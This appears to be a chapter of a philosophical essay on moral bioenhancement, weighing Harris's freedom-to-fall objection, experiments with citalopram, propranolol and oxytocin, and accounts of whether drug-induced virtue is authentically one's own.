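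These examples illustrate the philosopher Neil Levy's parity principle, that people should judge interventions in the mind by their costs and benefits, not by whether they are biological. Pugh uses it to argue that if critics give the freedom to fall only modest value, preventing serious harm will often outweigh it, but if they say that almost nothing outweighs it, they have to condemn pink paint as well. He allows that critics might avoid this dilemma by finding a relevant difference between drugs and surroundings, for example that people have more control over influences they can perceive.

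I think the parity argument answers Harris's original objection but fails as a general defence of moral drugs. Nobody can consistently recommend moral education while holding that anything that makes wrongdoing less likely destroys virtue. But education usually gives a child more than inclinations. It also teaches her to ask for reasons, and she can later use that skill against what her parents taught her, as many people do when they abandon their parents' morality. A drug that increases sympathy doesn't teach this skill, though it need not damage the skill she already has. Sparrow draws a related contrast between education and manipulation. The comparison also depends on whether she can stop the treatment. A woman who dislikes what a daily pill is doing to her can throw it away, while a permanent change to her brain would be harder to undo than most upbringings.

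### Harris's reply and what becomes of the objection

Harris replied to DeGrazia in 2014 that he did not believe moral bioenhancement was inherently wrong, and that he had been defending human enhancement for more than thirty years. The quotations in Diéguez and Véliz show how far his objection had shifted. He objects to interventions "designed to bypass reasoning and act directly on attitudes", because manipulating attitudes in this way subverts freedom and bypasses morality. He explains that his objection is to how people acquire values and preferences, and he wants them to remain free to test those values by asking whether holding them does any good. He now describes the freedom to fall as the freedom to decide, based on what is best all things considered, whether to fall.

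Diéguez and Véliz explain the change by separating two features that philosophers often associate with free will. One is self-determination, which means that the agent and not some outside will governs her actions, and the other is the availability of alternatives. Harris's original argument concerned alternatives, while his 2014 reply concerns self-determination. The later objection is better, because the comparison with naturally kind people does not refute it. It is also narrower, since it gives him no ground for opposing a form of moral bioenhancement that leaves people's capacity to reason intact. He had already granted in 2013 that some forms would leave room for freedom. In 2016 Harris asked whether anything that deserves the name of moral enhancement could deny people the chance to choose for themselves to try to be good. People can try to be good without any real prospect of doing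 evil, so this too is a different demand from the freedom to fall.

Diéguez and Véliz offer several examples against the original objection. One is that homicide rates in Europe have fallen a great deal over the last few centuries, thanks to education, prosperity, legal reform and other causes. They say it would be absurd to conclude that Europeans have become less free. They are right about that, but wrong to describe these changes as reducing the freedom to fall. A modern European can still kill his neighbour, but is less likely to want to. The example shows only that wrongdoing can become rarer without people becoming less free.

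Diéguez and Véliz also imagine Jane, who has one dollar to spend in a shop where everything costs a dollar. One version of the shop stocks ninety-nine items, and another stocks the same items plus a bag of rat poison. Jane has no rats and buys the same chocolate in both. They argue that she is no less free in the shop without the poison, and that an enhanced person is likewise no less free for losing an option she sees no need to choose. This works for people who never wanted to do the wrong in question. Someone who lost the desire to do it through treatment is more like a customer who came in for the poison. He and his neighbours may well be better off without it, but Diéguez and Véliz cannot say that he lost nothing he cared about.

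Their most original suggestion is that enhancement might give people new options as it takes old ones away. A woman in conflict with a rival may see only two options, leaving the city or killing him. If an enhancement eased her hatred and fear and helped her understand the quarrel, killing him might become impossible for her, but she might notice that she could persuade him or make amends. This is plausible, since angry people often see too few possibilities. But the treatment would have to improve her understanding as well as her feelings. A drug that merely dulled her anger might leave her just as unable to think of making amends, and less willing to stand up for herself.

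Diéguez and Véliz answer the later objection differently, by citing an experiment. Sellaro and colleagues (2015) passed a weak electric current through the scalps of 60 Dutch students to stimulate the medial prefrontal cortex, a brain area involved in forming impressions of other people. The students' implicit bias against people with Moroccan names decreased. Diéguez and Véliz argue that the stimulation bypassed reasoning, because nobody gave the students arguments or made them aware of their prejudice. Yet it seems to have increased the students' control over their own reactions, letting them respond to the actual situation with less interference from bias. If so, an intervention can bypass reasoning and still leave a person more able to act on reasons.

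One laboratory study of a temporary effect is weak support, as they acknowledge, and the mechanism is uncertain. But the distinction does not depend on the experiment. Coffee bypasses reasoning when it wakes up a tired judge, and she then reasons better. Harris should object instead to treatments that leave people worse at weighing reasons, however they work. Diéguez and Véliz accept that some treatments would do this. They say that increasing someone's empathy by hypnosis or with alcohol limits her freedom, because she then obeys the hypnotist or loses some control over what she does. They add that an enhancement imposed without consent could limit or even nullify a person's autonomy, especially in her first actions afterwards, before she has time to reflect on how she has changed.

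## Whether changing feelings with drugs makes people act for better reasons

Harris's defence of the freedom to fall concerned whether a person could still do wrong. His later objection, that some treatments bypass reasoning, could apply even to a treatment that left people free to do wrong. A woman who takes a drug that makes her more generous may be as able as ever to keep her money, but Harris could object that she gives because of the drug and not because she sees why she should. If he is right, the drug has changed what she does, and perhaps how she feels, without making her any better at morality.

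This dispute is partly philosophical, about what it takes to act for a good reason, and partly empirical. Since about 2010, experimenters have given volunteers several ordinary medicines and measured their moral choices, so both sides' claims can be compared with the drugs' effects.

### Prejudice and false belief

Douglas points out that Harris would accept some biomedical routes to better morals. Harris would accept a drug that reduced xenophobia by improving people's thinking, so that they stopped believing false things about foreigners, and he puts such a drug in the same class as a good education. He objects to drugs that change emotions directly, without first making anyone's reasoning or beliefs more accurate. *Smarter Than Thou, Holier Than Thou* quotes part of his reason, which is that anyone who claims to act morally must be ready to defend her actions with reasons, and "I just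 felt like it" is never a respectable reply. He traces racial hatred to false beliefs and recommends education to counter it.

Douglas answers with the case of James, a judge who grew up in a racist environment. Emotional reactions from his childhood still incline him to steer jurors towards a guilty verdict, or to recommend a harsher sentence, when the defendant is African-American. James knows that these reactions affect his work and that they are unjust, so he has little left to learn from education, but a drug that weakened them might help.

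Douglas also cites evidence that reactions like James's do not depend on false beliefs about race. Psychologists call fearful or disgusted reactions to people of another race "implicit racial bias". Some studies found that the strength of this bias does not correlate with belief in racial stereotypes, and that the two lead to different behaviour. Brain imaging links the bias to the amygdala, a region involved in fear, and stereotypes to systems involved in reasoning.

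Douglas argues that even if a false belief did cause the aversion, a treatment could reduce the aversion without correcting the belief. Painkillers, for example, reduce pain without removing its cause. Therapists treat fear of spiders by showing patients a series of increasingly spider-like things, and the fear can fade even while the patient still thinks spiders are poisonous.

This refutes the claim that only education could work. It does not meet Harris's demand for reasons, but James can meet that demand himself. He can explain why he took the drug, and afterwards he can defend his sentences by pointing to the facts of each case. Before he took it, the defendant's race partly explained some of his sentences, and he could not have defended that influence.

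Douglas suggests that one might see a treatment that gave him a powerful desire to donate to charity as a brute force restricting his true self, whereas a treatment that reduced the biases distorting his reasoning would seem to make him freer. The bypassing objection is therefore much stronger against drugs that add a motive than against drugs that remove an interfering one.

### The anger that morality needs

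Harris's second worry about blunting emotions comes from the British philosopher P. F. Strawson, who argued that resentment, indignation and gratitude are part of treating other people as responsible for what they do. Someone who never resents a deliberate wrong has begun to see the wrongdoer as a problem to manage. Harris concludes that the dispositions that seem to lead people into wickedness are also necessary for any moral life, so a drug that weakened them could reduce wickedness but also damage moral life.

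Douglas accepts that nobody could live well without self-love and love of one's family, even though they make people partial, and that a little envy can spur people to good work. He doubts that xenophobia is ever useful in normal circumstances. He also notes that the same feeling can help in one role and hinder in another. For example, strong sympathy for victims makes someone a good charity worker but a bad judge. A real improvement would therefore have to adjust an emotion precisely to the person and her circumstances, and Douglas grants that the drugs available now or soon are imprecise. He compares them to other medicines, almost all of which do harm in excess, and points out that doctors respond with caution and better treatments rather than by giving up medicine.

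A patient who takes too much of a medicine usually feels ill and complains. But someone whose resentment has been reduced too far by a drug may notice nothing wrong, because resentment would have alerted her that others were treating her badly.

Douglas himself also warns that people will use drugs that change emotions to serve the moral beliefs they already have, so someone with terrible beliefs could use them to become worse. Heinrich Himmler, for example, believed that morality required the extermination of the Jews, and might have regarded suppressing sympathy for them as a moral improvement. Harris is right at least that people need to know which feelings are at fault before they change them.

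### Behaviour, feeling and reasons

Sparrow thinks that Savulescu and Persson fail to distinguish three things a drug might do: change how someone behaves, change how she feels, or get her to act for the right reasons. Sedative gas can stop an assault, but nobody would say it morally enhances the attacker.

A drug that alters feelings does more than the gas, but such drugs are already familiar. Beer or marijuana can make someone feel love instead of apathy. A stiff whiskey may give a frightened man the courage to do the right thing once, but it does not make him a better man, and it might equally give him the courage to commit a burglary. Ecstasy encourages compassion and empathy, but Sparrow expects people who take it to behave worse in the many situations where acting well means following an abstract principle or helping distant strangers instead of the people nearby.

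Sparrow sets a stricter test for acting for the right reasons. When people praise someone for helping a person in need, they assume that she would not have been moved in the same way if there had been no need. A good motive should disappear when the reason for it does. A drug that made a man want to help everyone he met would fail this test, even on a day when everyone he met happened to need help. Some Kantian accounts of morality also require the agent to recognise and accept the reasons she acts on. Sparrow remarks that a drug would have to be very good to make people love only what is worthy of love.

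Applied strictly, the test would fail natural feelings as readily as drug-induced ones. Many warm-hearted people feel sorry for swindlers with a sad story, but we don't conclude that their warmth is worthless. A more sensible test is whether a person's motives follow the reasons more closely after the treatment than before. Ecstasy would probably fail this version too. James's drug would pass, because it would make his severity depend less on race, which is no reason for severity, and more on the crime.

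Sparrow partly concedes this in a footnote. He allows that a drug that removed rage or irritation might make people more responsive to moral reasons, though he adds that sedatives, beta-blockers or alcohol can already do this at times. He is still inclined to say that if such a drug causes someone to do the right thing, it is less appropriate to say that she acted *for* those reasons. But suppose a referee sleeps well before a match, keeps her temper, and awards a penalty for a foul that she would have been too irritable to judge fairly the day before. The sleep helped her judge well, but her reason for awarding the penalty was the foul. It is hard to accept that a tablet with the same effect would make the foul any less her reason.

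### More sympathy in response to reasons

Persson and Savulescu say that their critics have misunderstood what they want to enhance, which is the capacity to feel more sympathy in response to reasons for it, such as another person's suffering. They never meant waves of sympathy that arise whether or not there is anything to sympathise with. Sympathy is always for something, so a drug that clouded awareness of suffering could not enhance it, and moral enhancement on this definition depends on reasoning.

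They also argue that Harris's account has a gap. He holds that a person who feels little sympathy for the global poor has no moral problem if she knows what is right and knows that she ought to do it. He calls enhancing sympathy "ethically otiose", meaning that it serves no purpose. But some people know that they ought to help and still do not. Harris says they need something like stiffening the sinews and summoning up the blood, phrases he takes from Shakespeare's *Henry V*.

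Persson and Savulescu reply that these metaphors can only refer to a stronger motive, and that more sympathy would provide one. They seem to be right, since a weak-willed person already has the knowledge that Harris's remedies would give her. People at the psychopathic end of the range may know intellectually that they ought to help but feel no sympathy, so more knowledge would help them even less.

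However, a definition does not prove that any drug meets it, and even sympathy that responds to reasons can make people act less fairly when it grows stronger. Persson and Savulescu admit that sympathy concentrates on suffering people can see and neglects suffering distant in space or time, so people have to use judgement to correct it. Strengthening sympathy can increase the bias they have to correct. Suppose a nurse feels eight units of sympathy for the patient in front of her and two for an equally sick patient on the waiting list, but treats them equally because her sense of fairness can overcome a difference of up to seven. If a drug doubles all her sympathy, the difference rises from six to twelve, and she puts the visible patient first. Her sympathy for each patient still responds to real suffering, but she now treats them less fairly.

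### Whether one stronger disposition upsets the rest

The nurse's case illustrates a danger that the philosopher Nicholas Agar sees in moral bioenhancement in general. In *Moral bioenhancement is dangerous* (2015), he argues that normal moral judgement involves a balance among several capacities. A treatment would strengthen only some of them, upsetting the balance and probably leading to mistaken judgements.

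Drake's (2016) reply, *Is Moral Bioenhancement Dangerous?*, summarises why Persson and Savulescu think little of the normal balance. They object that people with this balance are biased towards the near future, ignore the suffering of great numbers of people, treat harmful acts as far worse than harmful omissions, and overlook harms to which many people each contribute a little. Drake argues that unusual strength in one moral capacity does not necessarily make someone's judgement worse. Someone with an exceptional sense of fairness, for instance, need not be any less kind.

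Drake is right that imbalance is not inevitable, but the nurse's case shows that it is possible. How likely it is depends on how sympathetic a person already is. More sympathy would bring a callous man closer to a normal balance, but it might push someone soft-hearted further from one. This is a problem for the argument from Ultimate Harm, which calls for enhancement on a scale that would include many people who are not callous.

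### Citalopram and the aversion to causing harm

The best-studied drug in this debate is citalopram, a common antidepressant that prolongs the action of serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain. In *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion*, Crockett, Clark and colleagues (2010) gave it to healthy volunteers, 24 of them according to a summary that NEJM published for clinicians. In this double-blind experiment, each volunteer took citalopram, a placebo and atomoxetine, which acts on the messenger noradrenaline, at different times.

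The volunteers judged a set of moral dilemmas. A standard dilemma of this type asks whether it is permissible to push a large man off a footbridge so that his body stops a runaway trolley that would kill five workers. The volunteers were less likely to approve of harming one person to save many when they were on citalopram. In *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior*, Siegel and Crockett (2013) report that this effect appeared only in dilemmas where the harm was personal and emotionally vivid.

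The volunteers also played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, neither player gets anything. People typically reject offers below about 30%, which costs them money but punishes the unfair player. On citalopram, the volunteers rejected fewer offers, although their judgements of the offers' fairness did not change. Crockett and colleagues attributed both results to a greater reluctance to harm other people.

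Sarah Chan and Harris disputed in a published letter that serotonin had altered moral judgement. Crockett, Clark and colleagues (2010), in *Reply to Harris and Chan*, answered that this objection rests on a narrow, rationalist definition of moral judgement that is out of touch with empirical research. They have a point, since most people would call a verdict on the footbridge case a moral judgement, however it was reached. But changing moral judgements doesn't necessarily improve them. *Normal Human Variation* notes that citalopram made people less likely to choose the utilitarian answer, the one that saves more lives, which utilitarians would call a change for the worse.

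The result should also trouble Persson and Savulescu, who count treating harmful acts as far worse than harmful omissions among the faults of normal judgement. Citalopram seems to have strengthened that tendency. Supporters of Harris can add that hurting someone is sometimes a duty, for instance to defend a third person, and that greater reluctance to cause harm might prevent people from doing it. The ultimatum game result is close to Strawson's concern, because the volunteers could still see that an offer was unfair but were more willing to accept it.

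The effect on the dilemmas came almost entirely from volunteers who scored high on an empathy questionnaire. If this pattern held more widely, the drug would do least for people with low empathy, whose enhancement matters most for the argument from Ultimate Harm.

### The price of a shock

Judgements about hypothetical trolley problems do not reliably predict how people act, so Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) used real money and real pain in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*. They gave 89 healthy volunteers either 30 milligrams of citalopram or a placebo, then measured what level of electric shock each found mildly painful. Each volunteer made 172 choices between more money with more shocks and less money with fewer shocks. The shocks would go to the volunteer in some choices and to an anonymous stranger in others. At the end, a computer picked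 one choice and carried it out.

The researchers summarised each person's choices with a number called kappa, which measures aversion to harm. Leaving out an adjustment for people's greater sensitivity to losses, the value of switching from one option to another is

ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

where Δm is the extra money and Δs the number of extra shocks. If kappa is 0, a person will accept any number of shocks for more profit. As kappa approaches 1, she will give up more and more money to prevent a single shock. Setting ΔV to zero shows that she is indifferent when the money per shock equals κ/(1 − κ), so kappa fixes a price for pain. Each person has one kappa for her own pain and another for the stranger's.

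On placebo, people valued avoiding each shock to a stranger at 44 pence and each shock to themselves at 35 pence, so they were somewhat more reluctant to hurt the stranger. On citalopram, these amounts rose to 73 pence for the stranger and 60 pence for themselves. Over the whole experiment, people on the drug chose about 35 fewer shocks for the stranger and 30 fewer for themselves than people on placebo. The effect was larger in people who received a higher dose for their body weight.

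The two groups overlapped a great deal, even though these figures look dramatic. The reported test statistics imply that the groups' average aversion to harming others differed by roughly half a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person on citalopram would be more averse to hurting the stranger than a randomly chosen person on placebo about 63 times in 100, compared with 50 if the drug did nothing. People on citalopram still traded the stranger's pain for money, but at a higher price.

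The drug does better than whiskey on Sparrow's test. The volunteers' reluctance depended on how many shocks were at stake, so the drug seems to have made them give more weight to a real reason, which is close to what Persson and Savulescu say they want. But it increased their aversion to their own pain by the same amount, so it did not make them care more about others relative to themselves. Outside the laboratory, someone with a stronger aversion to all pain might be less willing to run into a burning building.

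In a parallel experiment with 86 volunteers, the researchers tested levodopa, which raises dopamine levels. Those on levodopa no longer showed significantly more concern for the stranger's pain than for their own, and they gave the stranger about ten more shocks than the placebo group did. The effect was weaker than citalopram's and only just reached statistical significance. If the effect is real, a drug prescribed for Parkinson's disease can unintentionally make people slightly less considerate.

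### Later serotonin trials

The 2015 experiment supports the general idea that serotonin increases aversion to harm, but it used a different task and so does not replicate the 2010 findings. Siegel and Crockett cite an analysis of 175 samples, totaling more than 6,500 people, that found a reliable link between lower serotonin function and more aggression. The analysis could not explain why the studies varied so much.

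Later trials have mostly been small. *Effect of acute citalopram on self-referential emotional processing and social cognition* (2020) reports a test of whether a single dose makes people more prosocial. The researchers published their plan in advance and tested 41 volunteers. A trial of that size would miss an effect as large as the one from 2015 about two times in three, so its result is weak evidence either way.

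*Impressions about harm are formed rapidly and then refined, modulated by serotonin* reports a trial closer to ordinary medical use, in which 74 people took citalopram or a placebo for a week. They watched other players split small sums fairly or unfairly, and rated how much each player was motivated by self-interest and how much by a wish to harm them. The paper concludes that serotonin affects how people refine these impressions. If so, the drug affects feelings and also beliefs about other people's motives, which makes Harris's line between changing emotions and improving cognition hard to draw in practice. But a belief can change without becoming more accurate, and Harris would welcome only changes that improve accuracy.

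In *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity*, Langley, Armand and colleagues (2023) gave healthy people escitalopram, a close relative of citalopram, over a longer period. They found that the drug affected how strongly reward and punishment guided participants' choices, which is a general feature of learning and not a moral one.

### Propranolol and implicit racial bias

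Propranolol, a beta-blocker prescribed for heart conditions, is the nearest real equivalent of James's drug. Sylvia Terbeck and her colleagues gave people a single dose and then an implicit association test, which involves sorting words and photographs as fast as possible. People score as biased if they are slower when "good" shares a key with black faces than when it shares one with white faces. The team's paper, *β-Adrenoceptor blockade modulates fusiform gyrus activity to black versus white faces*, reports that propranolol significantly reduced this bias but had no effect on explicit prejudice, the attitudes people state when asked. The researchers suggest that arousal from noradrenaline, which propranolol blocks, contributes to some implicit bias.

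This gives some support to both Douglas and Harris. The drug reduced an aversive reaction without correcting any belief, as Douglas said a drug could. It also did not change the explicit prejudice that Harris had in mind when he recommended education. According to *Noradrenaline effects on social behaviour, intergroup relations, and moral decisions*, the correlation between implicit and explicit attitudes to other groups is usually below about 0.15, so a person can have either without much of the other. The drug might help a judge like James, who rejects his own reactions, but it would probably not help a convinced racist.

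It is unclear whether propranolol would make James fairer in court. The test measures differences in reaction time, and psychologists dispute how well such scores predict what people do. The same team later studied the drug's effect on brain activity while people viewed black and white faces, but brain activity is an even weaker guide than reaction times to how a judge would sentence anyone. The finding needs independent replication with decisions that have consequences. Even if it held up, propranolol reduces arousal generally, so a dose that calmed James's reaction to a defendant's race could also calm his indignation at what the defendant had done.

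### Oxytocin and trust

Oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and breastfeeding, once looked like the most promising of these substances. Kosfeld and colleagues reported in 2005 that people who inhaled it as a nasal spray trusted strangers more. In their game, the experimenter tripled the money an investor sent to a trustee, who then decided how much to return, and investors on oxytocin sent more.

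The finding has not survived replication. The 2022 review *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* reports that six studies had failed to reproduce it by 2015. The senior author of the original paper and others then preregistered a large replication. Declerck and colleagues published the results in 2020 and concluded that the simple claim that oxytocin increases trust can no longer be endorsed.

In another experiment, researchers measured trust by how open participants left an envelope of confidential information about themselves. Oxytocin appeared to have one of the largest effects on behaviour ever reported for it. Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues repeated the experiment twice and found no significant effect (*Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust*, 2015). Their results rule out a large effect but not a small one.

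The evidence that oxytocin improves insight into other people's feelings is also weak. In one well-known experiment, 30 people picked the right emotion for about 27 of 36 photographs of faces after oxytocin and about 26 after a placebo spray. *Oxytocin-Trust Link in Oxytocin-Sensitive Participants and Those Without Autistic Traits* cites a later meta-analysis that found oxytocin had no effect on this test. The same paper looks for oxytocin's effect on trust among particular kinds of participant. This is reasonable to investigate, but results that appear only in subgroups often fail to replicate.

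More trust may not be a moral improvement anyway. Under Sparrow's test, trust should fade when the other person proves untrustworthy, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. *Oxytocin Facilitates Social Learning by Promoting Conformity to Trusted Individuals* describes one experiment in which oxytocin no longer increased trust after a betrayal and another in which betrayal made no difference. The paper's own finding is that oxytocin makes people conform more to those they already trust, and whether that is good depends on whom they trust. Other experiments suggest that oxytocin makes people favour their own group, which fits Fabiano's warning about parochial cooperation, but given the failures to replicate the trust findings, those results also need replication.

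### How strong and how specific the effects are

None of these drugs had an effect that came near to threatening anyone's freedom. Citalopram's effect on aversion to harming others was about half a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, two people picked at random from the placebo group would differ by more than twice that on average. If the drug made people unfree, ordinary differences in temperament would do so far more. These experiments do not show what years of treatment, higher doses or future drugs would do.

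Brain stimulation has produced far more alarming effects. Douglas recounts the work of José Delgado, a Yale physiologist who implanted electrodes in the brains of animals and people. Delgado stopped a charging bull a few feet away from him, and he induced sudden rage in a woman who was calmly playing the guitar. She had nothing to be angry about, so her rage completely fails Sparrow's test. Delgado hoped his methods would make people less cruel. Within months of his 1969 book, other scientists were defending the use of brain stimulation to put down civil rights riots, and others later used it to try to "cure" homosexuality. Sellaro and colleagues passed much gentler currents through students' scalps, and these changed only a score for implicit bias.

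The drugs are not specific enough to count as general moral improvements. Citalopram makes people more averse to pain of every kind and more tolerant of unfair offers, and propranolol reduces arousal whatever its cause. Each might improve a particular person in a particular role, as Douglas claimed. The hormonal treatment for paedophiles that Persson and Savulescu mention comes closest to having a precise target, because it weakens a desire that should never be acted on. Douglas argues that a repeat sex offender should take steps to weaken such desires unless he is rightly confident that he will never act on them again. An offender who asks for the treatment for that reason has done the moral reasoning himself, and the drug only makes it easier to act on his conclusion.

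## Whether enhanced virtue is one's own

While a repeat offender who asks for hormonal treatment wants to lose a desire, other people might want to gain a motive. Suppose that Martin has been cold to his family and colleagues for as long as anyone can remember, and at forty he decides to take a daily pill that makes him kind. A few months later he spends three nights in hospital with his sister because he can't bear to think of her lying there alone. Nobody forced him to stay, he could have gone home, and her need was a good reason for staying. He acted freely, at least as a compatibilist understands freedom, and for the right reason. His sister may still wonder whether the credit for his kindness belongs to him or to the pill.

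Her question is about authenticity, or whether a trait, motive or life is a person's own. The encyclopedia entry *Authenticity* (2014) begins the idea's history with sincerity. In *Hamlet*, Polonius tells his son to be true to himself so that he will not be false to anyone else. The Romantics took the phrase to mean that each person should live by his own nature and not imitate others. In the twentieth century Jean-Paul Sartre denied that anyone has such a nature, and held that people are only what they make of themselves. Bioethicists still disagree about this, and they judge Martin differently depending on which side they take.

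### Turning into someone else

Critics of enhancement often say that it would make someone a new person. The US President's Council on Bioethics warned in 2003 that people who try to be better than they are risk "turning into someone else". DeGrazia (2005), in *Enhancement Technologies and Human Identity*, argues that such warnings confuse two kinds of identity. Numerical identity makes someone one and the same individual over time, as a flower remains the same flower while it grows and wilts. Narrative identity is a person's conception of herself: her central values, the roles and people she identifies with, and the story she would tell about her life. A teenager who asks "Who am I?" is asking about her narrative identity, because she wants to know what matters to her.

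The pill leaves Martin's numerical identity intact. He remembers being cold, and most of his plans and beliefs are the same. Ending his existence and putting a kinder man in his place would be a terrible thing to do to him, but the pill has not done that. It may well have changed his narrative identity, as becoming a father might. The warning therefore relies on the badness of losing numerical identity to condemn a change in narrative identity. A critic who separates the two needs a further reason why Martin should not change his conception of himself if he wants to.

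### Fidelity to a self one discovers

The bioethicist Carl Elliott has done the most to supply such a reason, though he is ambivalent about it. *Enhancement Technologies and the Modern Self* traces people's unease less to the technologies than to the desires and aspirations they express. Elliott's best-known example is a suburban accountant who feels sad and alienated and might take the antidepressant Prozac. Elliott suggests that alienation may be the right response to the accountant's life. If so, the drug would make him feel better by cutting him off from something he had understood about himself.

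This example reflects a view of authenticity as self-discovery. According to *Authenticity*, supporters of this view believe that each person has a true self, a set of traits that define her whether or not she endorses them. On this view, she lives authentically if she expresses those traits when appropriate and keeps them even when she could gain by changing.

On this view, whether Martin's kindness is his own depends on what he was like before the pill. He may have grown up in a house where people mocked affection, and learned to hide his warmth so well that everyone took him for cold. If the pill removes his fear of ridicule, his kindness was his all along. But if he never had any warmth to hide, his coldness was as much a part of him as anything else, and the kind man at the bedside has departed from his true self.

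In his Oxford dissertation, *Authenticity and the Ethics of Self-Change*, Erler (2013) applies the idea of authenticity to moral traits. He imagines a sadist who takes a "morality pill". The sadist's cruelty is a core trait, but it is hard to believe that this counts against the pill, and Erler sees no reason for him to keep the trait on that account. Erler also doesn't think that natural traits are more valuable than acquired ones. He proposes that authenticity gives a person reason to preserve a core trait only when expressing it appropriately would have intrinsic value, meaning value for its own sake.

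The amended account no longer protects the sadist's cruelty, but it still protects many other traits. Erler is troubled by the case of an altruist who becomes a go-getter on Prozac, because a character of high moral worth has been lost. He also imagines Oscar Wilde taking a "kindness pill" that made him more like the Dalai Lama. Wilde might have become a better man but lost his scathing wit or his devotion to his art. Martin might lose something similar if his coldness made him a fearless judge of other people's work.

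Erler grants that people will disagree about which traits have this value. One of his cases is a gay man in a religious group that condemns homosexuality, who undergoes a therapy that replaces his desires with heterosexual ones. Erler stresses that no such therapy exists, and attempts at it tend to do harm, but he supposes that it works in order to test the idea of authenticity. He judges the change inauthentic because living openly as a gay man would have been valuable, and expects many religious conservatives to say the opposite. Disagreement about what counts as a moral improvement thus leads to disagreement about who someone really is.

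Anyone who accepts the amendment can no longer object to Martin's kindness just because it is new or unlike him. She has to name something good in his coldness, which will usually be difficult. If she succeeds, as she might with Wilde, her objection is that the drug destroyed something valuable, and she could have made that objection without mentioning a true self.

### Choosing who to be

In *Prozac, Enhancement, and Self-Creation* (2000), DeGrazia replied to Elliott that people partly decide who to become, rather than only discovering a self that already exists, and that someone can be true to herself while she transforms herself. Their exchange drew on cases from the psychiatrist Peter Kramer's *Listening to Prozac*, which described shy, hesitant patients who became confident and decisive on the drug. Some asked to stay on it after their original symptoms had gone.

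As Erler explains, DeGrazia holds that a project of self-creation is authentic if it is autonomous and honest. It is autonomous if it meets the three conditions on preference, identification and influence that DeGrazia also uses to define free action. Honesty means presenting oneself accurately, to oneself and to others. His example of dishonesty is a privileged schoolboy from the East Coast who puts on a southern accent to impress a girl from Louisiana.

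Martin satisfies the first requirement because he chose the pill, is glad to be kind, and would not disown how he became kind. Whether he satisfies the second depends on what he tells his sister. If he lets her believe that her illness changed his heart, he misrepresents himself much as the schoolboy does. On this account, his kindness would still be his own, but the way he presented it would be inauthentic.

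DeGrazia also examines whether any traits are so central to a person that changing them is wrong even for good reasons. His candidates include personality and psychological style, such as being worried or confident, suspicious or trusting. Psychotherapists already help people change their psychological style, and friends applaud someone who works on being less cynical or less painfully shy. DeGrazia concludes that nobody has to keep a particular style. He admits one sort of exception. A modest and sincere man who doesn't sparkle at receptions might do better to keep his modesty, because it is close to a virtue. This exception supports Martin's change, since he is becoming more virtuous.

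DeGrazia's account has trouble with people who change for the worse and are content. Erler describes a young composer whose influential teacher wants him to write in the teacher's own style. The composer thinks the teacher's views are backward, but he drops everything original from his work because a famous patron will make his career easier. Suppose he does this wholeheartedly and tells no lies. He seems to meet both of DeGrazia's requirements, yet most people would call him a sell-out.

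In a moral version of the case, Martin's brother Paul finds that sympathy holds him back in business, so he takes a pill that removes it, and he never regrets doing so. On DeGrazia's account, Paul's ruthlessness would be as authentic as Martin's kindness.

DeGrazia can accept this. A bad trait can still be someone's own; otherwise cruel people would never be responsible for their cruelty. Erler agrees that a person's true self may contain bad traits, but he is troubled by the loss of a good one. We can explain why that loss is bad without appealing to authenticity, because Paul should have kept his sympathy for the sake of the people he deals with. In moral cases, then, whether a trait is worth having seems to matter more than whether the person had it originally.

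Huang (2015) instead criticizes DeGrazia for neglecting rationality and the capacity to correct oneself, and argues that a satisfactory account of authenticity cannot rest only on identity or a person's own preferences. Suppose the pill leaves Martin so trusting that he gives his savings to a swindler, then to a second one, and feels glad each time to have been generous. He endorses his motives, and might go on endorsing them however long he reflected, but he lacks the ability to notice that his generosity has gone wrong. Requiring that he keep this ability would rule out drugs that make people approve of themselves too easily, but not moral drugs in general.

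Neil Levy, the philosopher who proposed the parity principle, thinks that defenders of enhancement need not choose between authenticity as self-discovery and authenticity as self-creation. *Authenticity* summarises his argument, which starts from people who have surgery to change their sex because they feel, for example, that they are really women in men's bodies. For them, a medical technology brings out a self that was already there. Levy extends the point to drugs such as Prozac, and some of Kramer's patients said that without it they were no longer themselves. Enhancement can therefore fit the ideal of self-creation when a person chooses it, and that of self-discovery when she finds herself through it.

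The argument shows that believers in a true self have no ground for condemning every enhancement, but it doesn't remove the disagreement about particular ones. If Martin says the pill let him be the man he always was, both camps can approve. If he says instead that the kind man is a stranger whom he prefers to the old Martin, DeGrazia would still approve, but someone who believes in a true self and does not accept Erler's amendment would not. Elsewhere, in *Is Authenticity Coherent?*, Levy asks why the suburban accountant should be the standard example of an inauthentic man. Some accountants like their work and family holidays at Disneyland, and a critic who calls them inauthentic may only be saying that she would not want to live like that.

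### Who wrote the life

Neither account gives any weight to who brought the change about. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas makes this central in *The Future of Human Nature*, which concerns people whose parents chose some of their genes. He worries about how such people could regard themselves, but does not claim that they are unable to act freely. In the passage that *Medicine as Culture Illness* (2025) quotes, he writes that the "programmed person" can no longer be certain that the natural roots of her life came about by chance. She may therefore lack something she needs to take sole responsibility for her life.

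On this view, people ordinarily treat their inborn traits as luck. Nobody intended Martin's sister to be impatient, so she alone is responsible for what she does about her temper. A woman whose parents selected her temperament knows that she has what Habermas calls "co-authors", and she may find it hard to see herself as the equal of people who planned part of her character. Habermas also argues, according to Metapsychology's review of *The Future of Human Nature*, that parents cannot assume their future child would agree to an enhancement, because a reasonable person might refuse it.

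By this standard Martin has done nothing wrong, whatever he was like before. *Will we be the authors of our lives?*, in Times Higher Education, points out that Habermas's case against parents designing their children gives no reason why a person should not later modify his own genes as part of his own plans. The same should hold for taking a pill. Habermas would object if Martin's mother had chosen his kindness before he was born, even though that kindness might be deeper and more stable than anything a drug could produce.

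One review of the book, New Humanist's *getting better all the time*, argues that everyone inherits a body, a mind and a world shaped by earlier decisions, and that enhancement threatens people's freedom no more than those decisions do. Habermas can answer that genetic design differs from ordinary inheritance because most of those decisions did not aim at a particular trait in a particular child, and because a child can argue with what her parents teach her but not with her genes. His complaint is then about the parents' power, and it would stand however the child felt about the trait.

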